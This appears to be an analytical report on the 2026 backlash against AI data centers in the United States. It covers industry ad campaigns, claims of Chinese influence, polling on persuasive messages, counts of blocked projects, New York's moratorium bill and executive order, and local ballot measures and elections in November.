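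At the end of August, a group called Build American AI announced a larger campaign, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group had about $50 million on hand, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Moore traces the group to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

In early August, Trump said that refusing data centers would be a mistake for Texas because they "could be bigger than oil", according to Goldenstein (2026). Later that month he said data centers were not taking power from the grid because companies were building their own plants. Some companies are doing so, but PJM's capacity auctions show that many data centers still rely on the grid.

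His "backwards and poor" post on August 31 also promised jobs and much lower taxes to communities that welcomed data centers. He wrote that anyone who killed "the Golden Goose" would have only themselves to blame. Axios reported that the post drew unusual frustration and confusion from his own followers. Baker at least answered complaints about water and power, and said the government should require water-saving cooling in new projects.

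### The letter about foreign influence

On June 4, three Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee sent a letter asking the Trump administration to investigate whether China was behind part of the opposition to AI data centers. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the committee's chair, signed it with Bob Latta and John Joyce. They asked FBI Director Kash Patel and the heads of the president's science and technology council for a briefing by June 18. Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* quotes their claim of evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns".

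The evidence was two reports, one by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, and one by the right-leaning group Power the Future. Portuondo (2026) found in *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* that the reports described funding links, similar messages and shared ideology. Neither report showed that a foreign government had coordinated with a particular American campaign. When asked that day whether China was funding the opposition, Trump said, "No, I'm not worried about it."

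Six days later, OpenAI gave better evidence that someone in China had at least tried to influence the debate. It had banned a group of probably Chinese accounts that posed as Americans and used ChatGPT the previous winter to write posts against data centers. But the posts got little attention, and OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said the debate "existed already", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). OpenAI's finding that the posts had little effect is more credible because the company needs data centers and would benefit if the public saw the opposition as foreign.

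Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said researchers there "haven't found much", though he couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers. But Kevin O'Leary, the Stratos developer, accused two Utah organizations of being Chinese "cells" and claimed that millions of dollars from China were involved. That doesn't fit the finances of one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, which had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in earlier years.

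On June 10, Senator Tom Cotton also asked the Justice Department for its own investigation (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026, *Cotton to DOJ*). His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing groups. In a July letter, Representative Gooden cited a Fox News report that a grand jury was looking into that funding (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026). In September, two House committee chairmen asked the Internal Revenue Service to examine tax-exempt groups, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026).

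By then Trump had changed his mind and was writing that a "SICK conspiracy" against data centers pleased only China. The same week, the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals, even at public demonstrations, may have to register with the government. Klippenstein thinks the warning was aimed at opponents of AI, but it doesn't name any data center protest.

An investigation of Singham could find that China paid for some activism, but such payments would poorly explain the views of most American adults. Even the pro-AI groups promoting the theory acknowledge other causes, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026).

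### What the message tests measured

In mid-May, the Rainey Center surveyed 1,010 registered voters from an online panel. It gave them favorable information about data centers and asked whether this made them more or less supportive. The net shift is the percentage who said "more" minus the percentage who said "less":

| What respondents read | Net shift |
|---|---|
| Trump's pledge requires technology companies to build their own power plants | +22 |
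| Data centers often bring better power lines, community funds and jobs | +28 |
| Modern data centers recycle water, and many reuse it for up to 10 years | +31 |
| A local data center would bring grid upgrades that benefit all residents | +33 |

In the Rainey Center's *Voters Are Persuadable, But They Want Accountability and Clean Energy* (2026), 37% said they were more supportive of data centers after reading about water, and 6% said they were less supportive. The report calls this a 31-point swing in support and says opposition "crumbles when voters get the facts". Neither claim follows from these answers, because some of the 37% may have supported data centers already, and others may still have been opposed, only less strongly. The 31 points are therefore not comparable with Heatmap's 51-point swing, which measured how many people were on each side.

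Some of the claims shown to respondents were also doubtful. They read that companies were "required" to build their own power, but later in the same survey they read that the pledge was voluntary and had no legal enforcement. After that, only 15% thought the pledge was enough, and 61% wanted Congress to make it binding. The most effective of eight arguments, at a net +37, was that critics had spread lies and that new data centers bring their own power "instead of drawing from the grid", which isn't true of data centers in general.

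Even when the statements are accurate, a shift measured right after people read them may not last, because people forget what they read in a survey. Rainey didn't report asking them again weeks later. Asking whether a fact "changes your view" also encourages people to say yes. And as in Milltown's poll, respondents didn't hear anyone dispute the promises. A better test would give the statement to a random half of respondents, show everyone the opponents' reply, and ask about a local data center a month later.

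The survey also tested the argument about competing with China, and it did poorly. Only 10% of voters ranked beating China in AI first among seven priorities for data centers, and 36% ranked it last. Voters put local concerns about electricity and water ahead of making it easier to build in the United States by 48% to 28%, though Republicans were evenly split. Rainey names no outside sponsor for the survey and published several findings that the industry would not like.

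Climate Power paid for a different test as part of its April poll. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reports that voters opposed a local data center by 9 points but supported one powered by clean energy instead of fossil fuels by 31. The coalition America Is All In published what appears to be the same survey, with almost identical wording, in *Americans receptive to local data centers powered by clean energy* (2026), so the two releases shouldn't count as separate evidence.

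Both figures behind this 40-point difference do measure support, but the difference reflects opinions of a different kind of project, so advertising alone couldn't produce it. Mentioning fossil fuels also gives people something worse to compare with. Voters opposed data centers with new coal plants by 21 points and those with diesel or gas generators next door by 18. The survey also started from fairly mild opposition. Adding 40 points to Heatmap's May result of −50 would still leave net support at −10.

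Climate Power has a political interest in the result. By August it was urging Democrats to campaign on data centers and clean energy, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). The preference is probably real, though, because the right-leaning Rainey Center found something similar. When it asked people which power source they would want for a nearby data center, 25% chose solar with batteries and 9% chose natural gas.

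### Opinion after the campaigns

Opposition was higher in Heatmap's August survey than in May, and higher in Politico's October poll than in July. The share of voters who would strongly support a data center nearby fell from 13% to 4% in the year to August, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*.

Opposition might have grown even faster without the ads, so this doesn't prove that they failed. Most of these surveys were also taken before Build American AI's campaign. Comparing similar towns with and without the ads would be more informative. But if voters changed their minds as easily as Rainey suggests, the tens of millions of ad views should have had some visible effect on the national polls.

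Learnewable's founder, Jeremy Solomon, thinks companies should publish each project's power use, water use and tax breaks instead. Microsoft has moved toward this by dropping its nondisclosure agreements with local governments. But even a good record may not win the public over. Solomon told Inside Climate News that counties with successful past projects were still less favorable than counties where nobody had ever proposed one.

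## Projects stopped, moratoriums passed and elections fought

Local opposition stopped or slowed many American data centers in 2026, but companies kept building at a record pace. New York became the first state to pause permits for very large data centers, and in November voters in about 40 towns sided against them. Those local votes directly affect what companies can build, but it is less clear whether data centers decided any of the bigger races that day.

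### Blocked, delayed and canceled projects

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the best-known count, found that between January and March, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Heatmap, which counts only cancellations, puts the number at about 25.

A canceled project is one the developer has given up, at least at that site. A blocked project has been refused approval, such as in a rezoning vote, but the developer can appeal or apply again. Saline Township, Michigan, for example, voted against a data center that is now under construction. A delayed project may still open at its full planned size, some months late.

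A cancellation may not be final, since a developer such as Natelli can try again in another county. Natelli blamed zoning changes for its withdrawal near Apex, North Carolina, but Rogelberg notes that the withdrawal also followed protests and petitions. Anyone counting such cases has to judge how much the opposition mattered.

A third tracker, Relae, found that 16 projects stopped in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion.

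| Tracker | Quarter of 2026 | What it counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | First | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Second | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | Second | Stopped | About 8 | – |
| Relae | Third | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Data Center Watch counted 45 projects in the second quarter, more than five times the number of cancellations Relae counted. Unless Relae missed many cancellations, most of the 45 had probably not been cancelled.

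The dollar values are the announced costs of whole projects, not money lost, so a $2 billion campus that opens six months late can add the full $2 billion to the total. A few very large projects can also change the total a lot. Relae's 16 projects averaged $4 billion each, compared with about $1.7 billion for Data Center Watch's 75. Johnson's article gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be an error for $271 billion.

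Data Center Watch's lower second-quarter figure doesn't necessarily mean opposition was easing. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the 45 projects made up more than half of the large ones the firm began tracking that quarter. That share may overstate opposition, because a firm that follows opposition may hear about projects because people oppose them and miss others that win approval quietly. The number of opposition groups barely changed, rising from 833 to 843.

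Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs, sells its detailed reports, so like Heatmap it benefits when developers worry about opposition. But it also published a large drop in its own count, which suggests it isn't only trying to alarm customers.

Many projects would have been late even without opposition. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the 140 data centers due to open in 2026 to miss their dates. Sightline blamed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as opposition. A six-month moratorium may not further delay a developer who is already waiting two years for a grid connection.

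### How much building went ahead

The real estate firm CBRE found record data center construction in the first half of 2026. Capacity in the main US markets reached 10.9 gigawatts, and only 1.4% of it was vacant, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the market with the most construction.

So little data center space is vacant that developers have a strong reason to try again after a refusal. Opposition may help companies that already own data centers, because a shortage lets them charge higher rents. Vincent lists local approval alongside power and fiber connections as a concern in choosing sites, which suggests developers now take it seriously.

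Uko (2026) also points out in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that investment was still rising. The largest technology companies together raised their spending plans during the year. This doesn't show how much they would have built without opposition, and many projects that opened in 2026 were approved before opposition became common. So far, though, opponents seem to have affected where and when companies build more than how much they build.

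### Local moratoriums and state bills

By July, local governments had adopted more than 100 moratoriums, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). That is a tiny share of the nearly 39,000 counties, cities and townships in the United States, though many of the moratoriums are presumably in places where developers want land. The total overstates how many are in force at once, because moratoriums expire. The one-year ban in St. Charles, Missouri, for example, began in August 2025.

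Some governments now restrict data centers before a developer proposes one. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes examples from Alaska to Florida, and Cleveland's city council has approved a temporary pause on new standalone data centers. An early moratorium can keep a developer from buying land in the area, even if it stops no known project and so doesn't affect the project counts.

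Residents have sometimes forced the decision. On June 2, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 86% to 14%. At least one planned data center was almost ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). In Mason, Michigan, opponents who thought the city's data center rules were too weak collected 700 signatures to overturn them. The council repealed the rules 4–2 instead of holding a public vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

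State legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of the year, and moratorium proposals appeared in 14 states. Few of the moratorium proposals advanced far, and Oklahoma's, for example, failed. States have had more success with narrower rules. In March, South Dakota's governor, Larry Rhoden, signed two laws with new requirements for large data centers, including on infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch.

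### New York's bill and the governor's order

New York has had both a moratorium bill and a moratorium order, which several reports confused. The legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) explains that the one-year pause would begin only when the governor signed the bill.

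In May, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, said, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium," according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*. On July 14 she announced one anyway, but through Executive Order 62 rather than by signing the bill. That day, 710 WOR's *NY Governor Hochul To Sign Data Centers Moratorium* (2026) predicted that she would sign the bill. Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, correctly reported that she had decided to act on her own.

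| | The legislature's bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data center | 20 MW or more | 50 MW or more |
| What it pauses | Any new approval from the Department of Environmental Conservation | Only that department's discretionary approvals |
| Length of the pause | One year from signing | Until the state completes an environmental review |
| Projects that can continue | Those already under construction | Those with a complete application before July 14 |
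| Renewable power | One-third by 2030, rising to 90% by 2040, for data centers of 5 MW or more | No fixed requirement |
| Community benefits | Developers must fund them | Guidance for local negotiations |

Both exempt facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The order also does not affect local permits (DLA Piper, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York*, 2026), so a town can keep processing a rezoning while the state permit is on hold.

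The difference between the size limits probably matters less than it seems. At the end of 2025, developers were asking to connect 48 large projects to New York's grid, with a total demand of about 12,000 MW. They average 250 MW each, so projects between 20 and 50 MW can't account for much of the total. However, the order gives developers a reason to stay just under 50 MW, and Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) suggests that clients consider doing so. It also notes that projects needing only routine state approvals can still go ahead.

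The order is stronger than the bill in one way, because its pause continues until the review is done. The bill's pause would last a year, but the state would have 18 months to finish its study, so permits could resume six months before the results came out. The order doesn't set a one-year limit, although Hochul has called it a one-year pause. A quick review could end the pause sooner, and a governor can change or cancel an executive order without the legislature.

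To reduce secrecy, the bill would also require a developer to hold a public hearing at least three months before getting a state permit, and to give residents 30 days' notice. The notice would have to explain the project's energy use, water use and tax breaks. In many of the disputes over nondisclosure agreements, residents didn't get that information until it was too late.

Hochul's administration suggests that local governments ask for $1 million in community benefits per megawatt, which would be $300 million for the 300 MW project that Lysander residents opposed in May. But this is only guidance, and a small town negotiating with a large company may get less.

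The technology industry preferred the order to the bill. Julie Samuels, who runs the trade group Tech:NYC, called Hochul's position "pretty moderate". The group's members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. According to *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026), the order let Hochul adopt the popular part of the bill without its renewable power rules, some of which would apply to existing data centers. Hochul said she ordered the pause because of the number and scale of pending projects. New York voters supported a pause by two to one in a Siena University poll in August.

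By early December, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill. The legislature passed more than 750 bills in 2026, and in September *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) listed this one among those waiting for her. It had not yet reached her desk on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). That day the bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, and more than 100 other New Yorkers called on Hochul to sign it, according to a Food & Water Watch release on Targeted News Service. She has until the end of the year to decide.

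The dispute has moved to the environmental review, for which the Public Service Commission issued a draft plan on September 17. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), a local news report, says the review will cover water, air quality, noise and public health. But 24 groups, including Earthjustice, complained that the plan mainly concerned how data centers connect to the grid, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate if the review considers noise and water only as effects of new connection rules.

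Fifty-six legislators asked for a longer comment period and hearings around the state (New York State Senate, *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment*, 2026). Climate Families NY, an environmental group, fears that Hochul is rushing the review, which would end the pause early (*Gov. Hochul*, 2026). A narrow review would probably be faster, so the two complaints are connected.

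### Maine and Illinois

Maine nearly acted before New York. Data Center Watch reports that the state came within one House vote of the country's first statewide ban. In April, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a moratorium that the legislature had passed.

Mills and Hochul, both Democrats, made their decisions less than three months apart. Hochul could set the terms of her pause, while Mills could only accept or reject the bill legislators sent her. Maine may reconsider the issue soon, because its next governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause on construction.

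Illinois paused its tax breaks for data centers but not their permits, so developers can still build there without the exemption. The pause addresses complaints about subsidies but not about noise or water. Some developers may go elsewhere, since most other states still offer tax breaks. For a state with more than 200 operating data centers, the pause is a more cautious step than a moratorium, and it saves public money even if no project leaves.

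### The local votes on November 3

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and sided against data centers on all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

| State | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | Voters approved bans or other restrictions |
| Illinois | 7 | All went against data centers; some were only advisory |
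| California | 1 | Ban passed |
| Florida | 1 | Ban on new data centers passed |
| Nevada | 1 | Voters refused to allow data centers in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area |
| New Jersey | 1 | Voters rejected an advisory question in favor of data centers |
| Wisconsin | 1 | Developments costing more than $450 million will need voter approval |
| North Dakota | 1 | Voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects |

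The remaining seven measures were in two other states. Ruddock counts 13 states in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026), perhaps because of a different definition. But *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes CNBC, which also counted 41 measures in 10 states.

In Ohio, the towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers above 25 MW. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them completely. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported changes to the charters of ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Jessica Baker, one of its founders, told Ruddock that several won more than 70% of the vote.

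Those margins are similar to the ones in polls that found the most opposition, such as Heatmap's. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban. The votes are useful evidence because people had to choose a side and the result had consequences.

But these towns aren't a random sample. Measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have organized, so the opponents' 40 wins in 41 votes don't mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way. In the only exception, Harwood, North Dakota, voters rejected an added review for industrial developments in general, and some may have wanted less regulation without wanting a data center.

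The binding measures are the clearest effect opponents had on Election Day. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Some towns rejected a specific proposal, while others passed bans before receiving one, after seeing what had happened to their neighbors. These early bans won't stop any projects already planned, but they leave developers fewer places to build in Ohio, which has the fifth-most data center projects of any state.

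### Data centers in the larger races

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress that day, and many of their winning candidates had campaigned against data centers. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, treats the results as a verdict on the industry. Ruddock is more careful and notes that voters were also worried about grocery and gas prices, corruption and immigration enforcement.

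In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". Build American AI, the pro-industry group, spent heavily in the state. The result shows that a candidate could attack data centers and win a competitive state, but the attack may not have decided the race, since Democrats also did well where data centers got less attention.

In Michigan, both Senate candidates were critical of data centers. Democrat Abdul El-Sayed supported a local moratorium in Ypsilanti Township, where residents are fighting a project by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Republican Mike Rogers had called in August for a pause. Voters who wanted a pause could choose either candidate, so the issue probably did little to distinguish them, unless people doubted that Rogers meant it.

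In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters were angry that billions were going to data centers while their schools were closing. Those voters objected to data centers as part of a complaint about public money, so it is difficult to separate the effect of data centers from that of the school closings.

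The strongest case that data centers influenced an election is the vote for Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities. Democrats kept the two seats they had won in 2025 and gained a third, taking control of the five-member commission for the first time since 1996. The commission makes decisions about electricity rates and power plants, and data centers affect both. But Democrats also won the race for governor with Keisha Lance Bottoms, who wants to pause data center construction, so some of the votes for commissioner may have come from people supporting the whole party.

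Hochul had put the moratorium at the center of her campaign, and her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, opposed it. But in an October Quinnipiac University poll, only 2% of likely New York voters said AI data centers mattered most in their choice, compared with 22% for the economy and 19% for the cost of living. Campbell notes that those two issues overlap with data centers, so the 2% leaves out people who care about data centers because of their electricity bills.

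That poll was taken before the election and covers only one state, so it can't replace a national exit poll. Still, its results make it unlikely that data centers alone decided races for governor or senator, unless the result was extremely close. A single project can dominate a local race, though, as in Festus, Missouri, or Box Elder County, Utah.

The industry's own spending also seems to have had little effect. Leading the Future, a political committee affiliated with Build American AI, is part of a network that spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona. Ruddock says it achieved little with the money. But Democrats won so widely that year that some of the candidates it supported might have lost however much it spent.

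### What officials can do next

The new governors will have more influence over data centers than most new members of Congress. Bottoms and Pingree both want statewide pauses, and two days after the election, candidates who supported moratoriums also looked likely to win the governorships of Kansas and Alaska. Hochul's order gives them a model that doesn't need a new law, but it works only if a state agency has permits to withhold. In states where most approvals are local, a governor would probably need the legislature to act.

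In October, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 15 states besides New York that were considering a ban or moratorium, so legislators in some of those states may send their governor a bill in 2027.

Congress has done less. The national moratorium bill is still in committee, and in September a Democratic senator blocked the bill on electricity costs that the House had passed.
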